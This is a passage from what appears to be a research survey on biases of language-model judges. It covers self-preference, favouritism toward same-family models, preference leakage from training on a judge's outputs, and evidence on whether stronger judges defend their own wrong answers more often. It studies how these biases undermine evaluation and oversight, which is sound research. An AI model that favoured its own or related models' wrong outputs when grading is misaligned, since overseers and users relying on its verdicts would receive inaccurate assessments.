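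Programs allow a stricter test because software can confirm that a rewritten program behaves as before. Mahbub and Feng took cases in which Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.3 70B had written a faulty program and one of six other models had written a correct one. Qwen3-Coder 480B rewrote the faulty program in a different style without changing its comments or output. After the rewrite, the Llama judges accepted the correct program more often in eight of the twelve pairings with the other models, and equally often in the remaining four.

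Recognition fell in only seven of the twelve, and those were not always the ones where the verdicts improved. The largest improvement was for Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-3.5, where it went from accepting 22.7% of the correct programs to 54.5%, while its recognition went from 13.6% to 14.3%. The percentages imply only about 22 cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, these results don't fit well with the idea that restyling works by hiding the author.

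Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, rewrote both programs in each pair by fixed rules, without a model. They deleted comments, built-in documentation and type annotations, renamed local variables, and standardised the layout. The rewritten programs passed the same tests as the originals. GPT-5 picked out its own programs from Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time before the rewrite and 45.2% of the time after it. A trained classifier could still tell the two models' programs apart 93.9% of the time, so the rewrite removed the clues GPT-5 was using but left other clues to the author.

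Only Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown a clear preference for its own programs. It chose them over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 64.2% of the time. The rewrite reduced this 11.0-point gap to 4.3 points, which is not significantly different from zero. Much of the original gap came from Claude's preference for documented programs. When only one program in a pair had documentation, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time if it had written one of the two, and 76% of the time if other models had written both.

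GPT-5's results also show that recognition need not lead to self-preference. When shown one of its own programs and one of DeepSeek-V3's, GPT-5 identified its own 78.8% of the time. But when asked which program was better, it chose its own no more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 chose GPT-5's (all three rates were 71% or 72%). One reason may be that the prompt told judges to ignore comments and formatting, which GPT-5 probably used to identify its code.

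### What a practitioner gains and loses

Synonym replacement is easy to apply and works with any judge, including those whose internals are closed. Its benefit is modest because a judge that chooses its own wrong answers less often may also reject some of its right ones. Mahbub and Feng measured the accuracy of nine judges across cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and cases where it was right. Accuracy rose for six judges, with the largest gain, 5.4 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and fell for three. The largest fall was 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with marked harmful self-preference. Mistral Small 24B chose correct rival answers more often than before, but its overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points, so it must have rejected more of its own correct answers.

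Heavier rewriting hides the author better but also changes more of the writing. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style, where guessing would give about 14%. Changing the writing may be acceptable when only the correctness of an answer matters. When the judge is supposed to assess clarity or tone, it ends up grading the rewriter's prose instead of the original author's. Removing the documentation from a program likewise removes something that a reviewer may have good reason to reward.

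Mahbub and Feng's results are a good reason not to let the judge do the rewriting, but a separate model can introduce errors or improve weak answers more than strong ones. Their synonym method also requires knowing which answer the judge wrote, because they altered only that answer and did not test altering both. Anyone who knows this can usually choose a different judge for those comparisons. Mahbub and Feng recommend keeping models from judging their own answers where possible, and consider a majority vote of several judges among the most effective remedies.

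## Favouring models of the same family

Family bias is a judge model's tendency to favour models from its own developer or lineage more than other judges do. A leaderboard that uses a GPT model as its judge could therefore rank other GPT models too high, even if the judge never scores its own answers.

Related models can become alike in several ways. Models from one developer often learn from much the same text, which may give them the same phrasing and mistakes. They may also go through similar post-training and so learn similar standards for a good answer. Developers also train some models on the output of other models, whose style they then pick up.

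Image captioning offers some evidence that judges favour models of the same family. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models describe 4,500 images and score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions did overall. After this adjustment, four models built on Qwen language models tended to favour one another, with 9 of the 12 scores between them above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses a trained component and training data from it. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also strongly favoured each other, so models don't have to be from the same family to show this bias. Koyama and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies can determine the cause for models with undisclosed training data.

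A judge can favour a relative in all these ways without any information about who wrote the text. Under the recognition hypothesis, the judge either mistakes the relative's text for its own or recognises it as a relative's, and favours it for that reason. Recognising a relative's text as such requires information about the judge's own lineage, which a model that misidentifies itself, as GLM 4.5 did, may not have.

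### Separating favour from quality

Suppose judge A accepts 70% of the answers by candidate A, a model of the same family, and 50% of the answers by other candidates. Other judges accept 60% of candidate A's answers, so these answers are probably better than average, and only 10 points of judge A's 20-point gap can be family bias. These 10 points, the difference between judge A and the other judges on the same answers, are called the family lift.

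The lift measures family bias only if judge A is generally no more generous than the other judges. If the other judges accepted only 40% of the remaining candidates' answers, judge A would be 10 points more generous to all candidates, and none of the 10-point lift would be family bias. This problem disappears in pairwise judging, because every vote for one answer is a vote against another.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, put this in a formula for a panel of four judges and four candidates, one of each per family. The support that judge j gives candidate c is

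P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c),

where b(c) is how much better or worse than average the judges find the candidate, and γ(j, c) is any further favour from this particular judge. For each candidate, the four values of γ add up to zero. If the related judge's favour is γ, the other three therefore average −γ/3, and the lift is γ + γ/3 = (4/3)γ. The candidate's quality b cancels out. If one instead compares a judge's support for its relative with its support for the other candidates, the result is (4/3)(b + γ), which still contains the quality.

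### Four open-weight families

Awuni and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's judge compared every pair of candidates on 194 requests, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. If the two orders produced different winners, each candidate received half a point. The table gives support in percent and differences in percentage points. The last column gives the comparison that is still affected by differences in quality.

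| Family | Support from related judge | Support from other judges | Family lift | Gap between relative and other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |

The lifts of the Qwen and Yi families are equal. Qwen looks far more biased in the last column only because all the judges favoured its answers more. All four lifts are statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. By comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points, though the two figures measure different things.

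The lift fully controls for answer quality only if all the judges are equally sensitive to it. A judge that guessed at random would support every candidate 50% of the time. The other judges supported Yi's answers 42.1% of the time, so guessing would give Yi's judge a lift of 7.9 points, slightly more than it showed. Yi's judge changed its pick in 53.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, so inconsistency may account for much of its lift. Qwen's judge was the most consistent of the four and Qwen's answers were the strongest, so its lift may come from recognising good answers more reliably than the other judges did. Without Qwen's judge, the average lift falls to 3.7 points.

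But indecision is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Guessing could account for at most about half of Gemma's lift, and it would barely affect Llama's, because the other judges supported Llama's answers about half the time. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a judge chose the same answer in both orders, the average lift rose to 21.1 points. They don't treat this as a better estimate, since it compares judges on different sets of pairs. For a subset of pairs on which two human annotators had agreed, they also added the annotators' choices to their statistical model, and the family effect stayed about the same.

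Awuni and colleagues write that no judge scored its own output, which would make this purely a family effect. But the larger model of each family judged the answers in the main run, and the smaller one judged the same answers in a repeat. If these eight models wrote the answers, the judges in one of the two runs must have judged their own answers. The average lift was nearly the same in both runs (6.7 and 6.6 points).

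### How much familiarity accounts for

Judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them, and text from a model in the same family is likely to be predictable. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability by recording the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

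Awuni and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a judge's support from the quality, style and length of the answers, and from whether the judge and candidate are related. The coefficient for being related was 0.299, so related candidates had about 35% higher odds of winning (e^0.299 ≈ 1.35). When they added the judge's familiarity with the text, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds.

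The 61% reduction doesn't show that familiarity causes that share of family bias. Shared training could make a relative's text both more predictable to the judge and closer to its preferences, in which case familiarity would only be a sign of shared preferences. Adding a variable to this kind of statistical model can also change a coefficient, even if the variable has nothing to do with the original effect. Awuni and colleagues therefore call the reduction descriptive and suggest an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

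Being related still predicted a judge's choices after this adjustment (p = 0.006), but the remaining 39% cannot be attributed to recognition because the measure of familiarity was too crude. It covered only the opening of each answer and reduced it to one average, so some of the effect of familiarity probably remains. Shared formatting habits, shared beliefs and differences in sensitivity to quality could also contribute. The control for style compared the general meaning and style of texts and may have missed features such as lists and hedging.

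The 61% is not evidence against recognition either. If a judge recognised a related model's text because it was predictable, adjusting for predictability would also remove part of the effect of recognition. The judges were never asked who wrote the answers, so the data cannot separate these possibilities.

### Human ratings as the standard

Other judges are a poor standard if they share a bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 requests and rated all the answers on up to six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained annotators rated every answer on the same scales. The researchers then fitted the model

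judge's score = generosity + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error,

along with an adjustment for each criterion. Each judge has its own generosity and its own β, the extent to which its scores follow the human ones. This handles the differences in sensitivity that complicate the comparison of Yi and Qwen. Self-preference γ and family bias λ are separate, so a judge's favour for its own text doesn't inflate the estimate for its relatives.

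GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own family higher scores than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This fits reasonably well with the results of Awuni and colleagues, where Llama had the smallest lift. The effects were small, but the models' average scores were also close together, mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, and a shift of 0.02 was enough to matter in a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The pattern remained after adjusting for length and after removing the two weakest models.

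Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias towards their own answers, although Claude judges in general favoured answers from other Claude models. If these judges favoured other Claude models because they mistook those models' text for their own, they should have favoured their own text at least as much. Shared preferences explain the pattern more easily, particularly if the newer Claude models' answers fit those preferences better than the older models' answers did.

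The human scores were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. Such noise makes a regression correct too little for quality, so if the GPT and Claude models wrote better answers than their rivals, some of the credit they deserved would be counted as family bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the human scores with scores from models of an unrelated family, and the results were similar. Their method also counts as family bias any taste that related models share but human raters don't. This is reasonable for measuring the bias, but it doesn't identify the cause.

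In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba. They collected human choices for 2,205 pairs of answers and tested whether twelve judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than the annotators and unrelated judges did. The judges showed this preference in nine of twelve combinations of judge and answering model, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-5 showed the largest preference, for answers by GPT-4, a much older model in its family. The preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety.

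However, GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0. The two figures come from different languages, because GPT-4 supplied the English answers and GPT-4o mini those in the other six languages. On average, GPT-4's answers were the shortest of the five models' in English, while GPT-4o mini's were the longest in every other language. Most judges favoured long answers more than people did, and a judge with an unusually strong preference for length could produce the same results as one with self-preference but no family bias.

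Judges from the same family also agreed hardly more than judges from different families did (a kappa of 0.30 against 0.29), apart from two closely related Llama models with a kappa of 0.64. If each family had strong preferences of its own, its judges should agree more often. A shared preference for a few features of text from their own family could still affect comparisons that include such text without raising overall agreement much.

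### Relatives judging one-word answers

Judges show some family bias even when the text offers almost no clues to style. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models fill gaps in 3,800 German medical statements with a single word or short technical term. Nine judges, including the same five models, marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. In five of six comparisons, a judge accepted answers from a model in its own family more often than judges from other families did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 6.2 points less often than those judges did.

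A judge can hardly recognise a related model by the style of one medical term, but it may share that model's errors. If both would name the wrong nerve, the judge will accept the wrong answer. General leniency could also explain the apparent favouritism. Philipp and colleagues compared judges on the same answers, which removes differences in quality, but they did not subtract each judge's extra leniency towards unrelated models. A lenient judge would therefore appear biased towards related models, and a strict one, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may be, would appear biased against them.

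Ten physicians also marked the answers. Their marks were the standard for the judges' overall accuracy, but the measure of family bias relied on other models. The physicians' marks would allow a better test of that bias, similar to the proxy baseline that Roytburg and colleagues used for a judge's own text. The test would check whether judges accept wrong answers from models in their own family more often than wrong answers from unrelated models, and whether they still do when both models gave the same wrong answer.

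### Models trained on a relative's output

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, created such relationships experimentally, which provides stronger evidence than comparing finished models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. These "student" models differed only in whose answers they had learned from. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

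The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is, its average win rate is 50%. Its win rate with its own teacher as judge is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5 14B, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% respectively.

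The near-zero results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each judge favours its own student because the two are related. GPT-4o and Llama each had a student in the comparison, yet they hardly disagreed about which was better. They may have similar preferences that Gemini does not share, or only Gemini may favour its own student. The two students are compared only with each other, so the score rises even if just one judge is biased.

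Li and colleagues also replaced the teachers with other judges from the same developers. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with closely related judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The researchers attribute this decline to the weaker relationship. The older judges were probably also less reliable, and a judge that guesses more often will show less preference for either student.

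Style appears to account for some of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The reductions for Llama and Gemini were smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. But in a separate test with human labels, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias towards models trained on GPT output, and the bias measure rose from 17.8 to 18.7.

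### Do judges mistake relatives' text for their own?

Li and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked the three judges to identify text by their own students, one answer at a time and in pairs. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50.

| Judge | One answer | Pair of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8 | 29.8 |

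None of the judges could reliably identify its student's text, although GPT-4o and Gemini together had shown the strongest leakage. Llama usually picked the wrong answer of a pair, so something other than authorship, perhaps quality, must have guided its choice. A small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contained clear signs of their origin that the judges did not use when asked about it.

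This is evidence against recognition causing preference leakage, but it has limits. Judges may respond to signs of authorship without reporting them. G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements suggest that models do this with their own text. Li and colleagues didn't check whether judges favoured the particular answers they attributed to their students. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers may also be harder to recognise than another GPT model, which shares much more of GPT-4o's training.

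It has not been tested whether ordinary judges favour models of the same family because they mistake those models' text for their own, as one Claude model might with another's. The studies that measured family bias did not ask judges whether they thought they had written the related model's text. St. Amand and colleagues trained judges to claim another model's text as their own, and those judges also ranked that text higher. This makes the explanation plausible, but these judges had been trained to make the mistake.

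A direct test would show each judge equally good answers from itself, a related model and an unrelated model, and ask which ones it wrote. If family bias arises because judges mistake related models' answers for their own, they should claim the related model's answers more often than the unrelated model's. Their bias towards the related model's answers should also shrink when they have good evidence that another model wrote them. Labels could supply that evidence, provided that they name the author without revealing that it belongs to the judge's family. If the bias stays the same, shared taste, shared beliefs or predictability would be better explanations.

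## Whether more capable models recognise and favour themselves more

Developers tend to choose their most capable models as judges, so a bias that grows with capability would do more damage than one that shrinks. The recognition hypothesis gives a reason to expect self-preference to grow, since more capable models may recognise their own text better and may therefore favour it more. Related models may benefit too, because a judge can easily mistake their text for its own. But capability could also improve recognition without affecting preference, or strengthen preference for reasons unrelated to recognition.

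### Recognition and capability

Stronger models score higher on recognition tests, but the quality heuristic alone would produce nearly the same rise. St. Amand and colleagues removed most of this effect by estimating recognition for authors with equal Elo, and their estimates follow no clear order by model strength. In pairwise tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has almost the same Elo, and Qwen 3.0 80B did better than both despite having a lower Elo.

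AwarenessBench covers a similar range of models, but tests whether they can tell their own text from human text. Li and colleagues gave 15 kinds of test, including this one, to 18 models ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to 2025 models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Self-recognition did not tend to fall as a model's overall score rose, though two of the other scores did. This is partly automatic, because self-recognition makes up a sixteenth of the overall score. Averaged over the models, most scores were 22% to 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect result. If self-recognition is typical, its average accuracy was between 61% and 73%.

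Rising scores on this test may only mean that newer models know better how a chatbot's prose differs from a person's, which would not help a judge distinguish its own answer from another chatbot's. A model's Elo rating is also a poor guide to its overall score on the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B have nearly the same Elo but very different scores.

### Strong judges usually have the better answer

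Chen and colleagues tested whether strong judges are right to favour their own answers. They had each of 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compare its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 exam questions from MMLU and the programming problems in MBPP+. Judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first and could call a tie.

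Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it. A model's accuracy on the task correlated with its accuracy as a judge at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for exam questions and 0.90 for programming, counting only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Better models also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are correct. In mathematics pairs with one correct answer, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B were right about 97% of the time when they chose their own answer. On exam questions and programming tasks, the figure was between 81% and 89%.

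These percentages are a poor measure of how well a judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. A judge that always chose itself would be right whenever its own answer was the correct one, so against weak rivals it would look both accurate and fair. Qwen2.5 72B came close to this on mathematics. Against five of its seven rivals, its accuracy as a judge was between 92% and 99%, because there were few cases where its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. It chose its own answer in all of those cases.

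The same judges are right much less often when they choose their own answer over a strong rival's. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own exam answer over GPT-4o's, it was right only 45% of the time, compared with 96% against Gemma 2 2B. Of the 11 judges, only Llama 3.3 70B was right more than half the time when it chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on these questions. Using a judge to compare leading models is closer to this situation than to the average over seven mostly weak rivals.

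Position bias probably explains part of the correlation between a model's capability and how often it chooses its own answers. Chen and colleagues record a tie if a judge picks different answers when the order is swapped, so a judge that always picked the first answer would never count as choosing its own. Qwen2.5 3B chose its own mathematics answers in 1.7% of comparisons and Qwen2.5 72B in 55.2%, but some of that gap may come from the larger model giving more consistent verdicts.

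### How often judges defend their wrong answers

More worryingly, Chen and colleagues found that when the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, stronger judges chose their own answers more often. This pattern was clear on mathematics and exam questions but less clear on programming. They suggest that models become more confident in their own answers as they become more capable, even when those answers are wrong.

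Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same judges and rivals. The table gives both sets of results for the Qwen2.5 family, as the percentage of these cases in which the judge favoured its own wrong answer.

| Judge | Mathematics: Chen | Mathematics: Roytburg | Exam: Chen | Exam: Roytburg | Programming: Chen | Programming: Roytburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
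| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 49.7 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 47.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 35.7 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 49.1 | 76.0 | 67.6 | 50.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 25.8 |

Only the exam questions show a rise in both experiments. On mathematics, the steep rise becomes slight and uneven, and on programming the rate falls by about half.

The two papers' results differ partly because the papers combine cases differently. Chen and colleagues calculate a rate for each of seven rivals and average the rates. Their 86.2% for Qwen2.5 72B averages five rates of 100%, one of 53.3% and one of 50%. The five 100% rates come from the weaker rivals, which rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5 72B fails, so a few cases determine most of the average. Roytburg and colleagues average over cases instead, and they use the judge's probabilities rather than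 its printed verdicts.

Ties are another complication, because the harmful rates that Chen and colleagues report probably leave them out, although the formula in the paper includes them. Qwen2.5 3B chose its own exam answer over GPT-4o's 28 times in 1,000, and did so in 58.7% of the cases where GPT-4o was right and it was wrong. If those cases included ties, there could be at most 47 of them, which is implausibly few for so small a model against GPT-4o. Counting ties would lower the rates of the weakest judges most and make the rise with capability steeper.

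### What remains after the proxy baseline

A judge might find its wrong answers just as hard to reject if another model had written them, so the raw rates need to be compared with the rates for other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues measured how much more each Qwen2.5 judge favoured its own wrong or inferior answers than other models'. The next table gives the differences in percentage points, with the number of cases in brackets.

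| Size | Exam (MMLU) | Mathematics | Programming | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | – | – | – | −0.2 (1,476) |
| 1.5B | – | – | – | −0.4 (1,369) |
| 3B | 2.8 (173) | −1.5 (71) | −0.4 (107) | −2.3 (1,370) |
| 7B | 10.3 (111) | 9.4 (29) | 6.6 (73) | 4.9 (2,261) |
| 14B | 12.9 (70) | −2.8 (28) | 6.9 (72) | 9.2 (900) |
| 32B | 17.1 (66) | 12.4 (24) | 0.5 (56) | 11.9 (873) |
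| 72B | 19.3 (50) | 20.0 (20) | 10.3 (45) | – |

The difference grows steadily with judge size on exam questions and, from 3B upwards, on everyday requests. It does not grow steadily on mathematics and programming, although it is largest for the 72B judge on both.

The Llama judges show a similar rise on exam questions, from −12.6 points at 3B to 0.3 at 8B, 7.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Two models of the same size can therefore differ more than most models of neighbouring sizes do. Meta trained the two 70B models differently after the initial training, which may matter as much as size. On mathematics, all four Llama judges gave slightly less support to their own wrong answers than to other models' wrong answers.

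On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 32B was much better than Qwen2.5 0.5B at rejecting inferior answers, but more biased towards its own. The 0.5B model favoured inferior answers about half the time, whether it or another model had written them. The 32B model favoured only 10.4% of other models' inferior answers but 22.3% of its own. Three other models decided which answers were inferior, so some of the 32B model's preference for its own may reflect a difference in taste.

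### Does size cause the rise?

The larger judges have too few cases for precise estimates. Qwen2.5 72B has only 20 cases on mathematics, and its reported p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 30 points. The same uncertainty makes the differences between the 7B, 14B and 32B judges on mathematics hard to interpret.

The cases also differ between judges, because a small model fails many ordinary questions while a large one fails mainly the hardest, including those with a tempting wrong answer. The same confident misunderstanding may produce both the large model's original answer and its verdict. Comparing answers to the same question controls for some of this, but not when the proxy made a different, less tempting mistake.

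Measured self-preference could rise with model size simply because of the quality of the proxies. For the largest judge in the pool, most proxies are weaker models, whose wrong answers may be badly argued and easy to reject. For the smallest, most proxies are stronger models, whose wrong answers may be more persuasive than its own. Small judges would then appear biased against their own answers and large judges biased towards them, even if none had any self-preference.

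Two of the checks that Roytburg and colleagues ran on their proxies bear on these problems. One used only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy, and the other only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over mathematics, programming and exam questions. (The averages for all proxies are somewhat lower than the results for the separate tasks imply.)

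| Judge | All proxies | Two closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −2.7 | −0.6 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | −3.9 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 2.1 | 13.5 |

With closely matched proxies, the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen judges shrinks from 15.5 points to 8.5. Poor matching may therefore explain a good part of the rise, though the smaller set of proxies also makes the estimates noisier. When the proxies share the judge's mistake, Llama 3.3 70B has the largest remaining preference and Llama 3.1 70B has none, so size alone doesn't produce the effect.

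Small judges may also be unable to show a bias. A judge that is close to guessing picks each answer in a pair about half the time, including its own. Some of the rise in self-preference with model size may come from judges becoming able to tell answers apart, which would let an existing preference affect their verdicts.

Nor do these results connect the rise to better recognition, which Roytburg and colleagues did not measure.

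### Fewer mistakes, defended more often

A stronger judge can make fewer harmful choices in total even if it favours its own wrong answers at a higher rate. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5 3B was wrong and a rival was right in 173 cases. It favoured its own answer in 53.9% of them, or about 93 harmful choices. Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own answer in 62.0% of such cases, but there were only 50, so it made about 31 harmful choices.

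Replacing the small judge with the large one would remove two thirds of the harmful choices, but about twice as many would depend on the judge having written the answer. Such choices make up 2.8% of the small judge's 173 cases, or about 5, and 19.3% of the large judge's 50, or about 10. These counts are rough because they cover only questions with a suitable proxy.

Which trend matters more depends on the use. A user who wants the most correct verdicts should prefer the stronger judge. A user who relies on a model to catch its own errors can be less reassured by a stronger judge, because the relevant cases are those in which the model failed. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model does a task before using it as a judge, and concentrating human review on tasks it does badly. That helps with types of task that have an answer key, but it doesn't identify the occasional hard question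 that a generally reliable model gets wrong.

### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges defend wrong answers because they repeat a hasty mistake, reasoning before the verdict might help. Chen and colleagues compared immediate verdicts with verdicts after step-by-step reasoning. They also tested versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further to reason at length. The table gives the results for mathematics. The last two columns show, in percentage points, Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers.

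| Judge | Harmful rate, no reasoning | Harmful rate, with reasoning | Harmful rate, long-reasoning version | Difference from proxies, no reasoning | Difference from proxies, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 | −4.7 | −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 | −2.8 | 18.4 |
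| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

In the original experiment, reasoning reduced the harmful rate for every judge. Immediate verdicts and ordinary reasoning can be compared fairly because the same model judged the same answers. The long-reasoning versions judged their own answers instead, so the answers and the failed questions changed along with the amount of reasoning. Any of these changes may explain why those versions did better.

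A lower harmful rate can mean only that the judge makes fewer errors on all answers. The proxy comparison tests whether reasoning also reduces the judge's extra favour for its own answers, and the results are mixed. On mathematics, that extra favour grew for three of the five judges.

In Roytburg and colleagues' tables for exam questions, reasoning raised the raw rate of self-preference for four of the five judges, but the difference from the proxies fell for all five. Their statement that reasoning increased self-preference on these questions is therefore supported only for the raw rate. Across mathematics, programming and exam questions, the difference from the proxies fell in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task. Reasoning probably helps a judge reject wrong answers, but how it affects a judge's preference for its own text is uncertain, partly because the runs with reasoning covered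 many more failed questions.

### Newer and stronger judges disagree

The judges in these size comparisons all date from 2024. Studies of newer models did not vary size within a family or use the proxy baseline.

Yang and colleagues' test of 20 judges gives little support to the idea that self-preference generally rises with capability. The judges split almost evenly between favouring and disfavouring their own answers, and two strong models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were on opposite sides. Differences in taste could produce this split, but if capability had a strong effect, most of the capable judges should have leaned the same way.

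Other results point the other way. GPT-5 was lenient towards its own faulty programs in the tests by Pombal and colleagues, and the medical study, whose judges were as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also found self-preference. Neither result shows a trend, because neither compares weaker and stronger versions of the same model under the same controls.

GPT-5's results also count against the idea that recognition leads to preference. In the tests by Barkhordar and Thapa, it usually recognised its own programs but did not favour them. If recognition caused the strong self-preference that GPT-5 showed in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, it should have caused it here too, unless the instruction to ignore comments and formatting suppressed it. Both results would make sense if GPT-5 repeated a misunderstanding when checking its own code, since this would matter most when the judge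 has to predict whether a program passes a particular test.

### Similar mistakes and related models

Greater capability could also lead judges to favour other models, even when they don't mistake those models' outputs for their own. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own, and that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

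Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Strong models therefore agree more than weak ones because they are right more often, so high agreement does not show that they make similar errors. Similar errors matter because a judge that fails on the same questions as another model, and in the same way, will accept that model's mistakes as readily as its own.

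This could extend a judge's favour well beyond its own family, but there is little sign so far that family bias itself grows with capability. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, the larger and smaller judges from each family showed nearly the same average lift. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without proxies from the judge's own family. If judges had favoured relatives' wrong answers almost as much as their own, removing those answers should have made the measured self-preference much larger. Average self-preference rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 points, though many of the judges in that average had no self-preference that could have extended to relatives.

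Converging errors would also make self-preference harder to detect. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to its own wrong answer and to any answer with the same mistake, but 0.4 to answers with different mistakes. If a quarter of the proxies share its mistake, the judge gives their answers an average of 0.5 and appears to favour its own by 0.3. If three quarters share it, the average rises to 0.7 and the apparent self-preference falls to 0.1. The judge is equally wrong in both cases, and a panel of models that make the same mistake is less likely to correct it.
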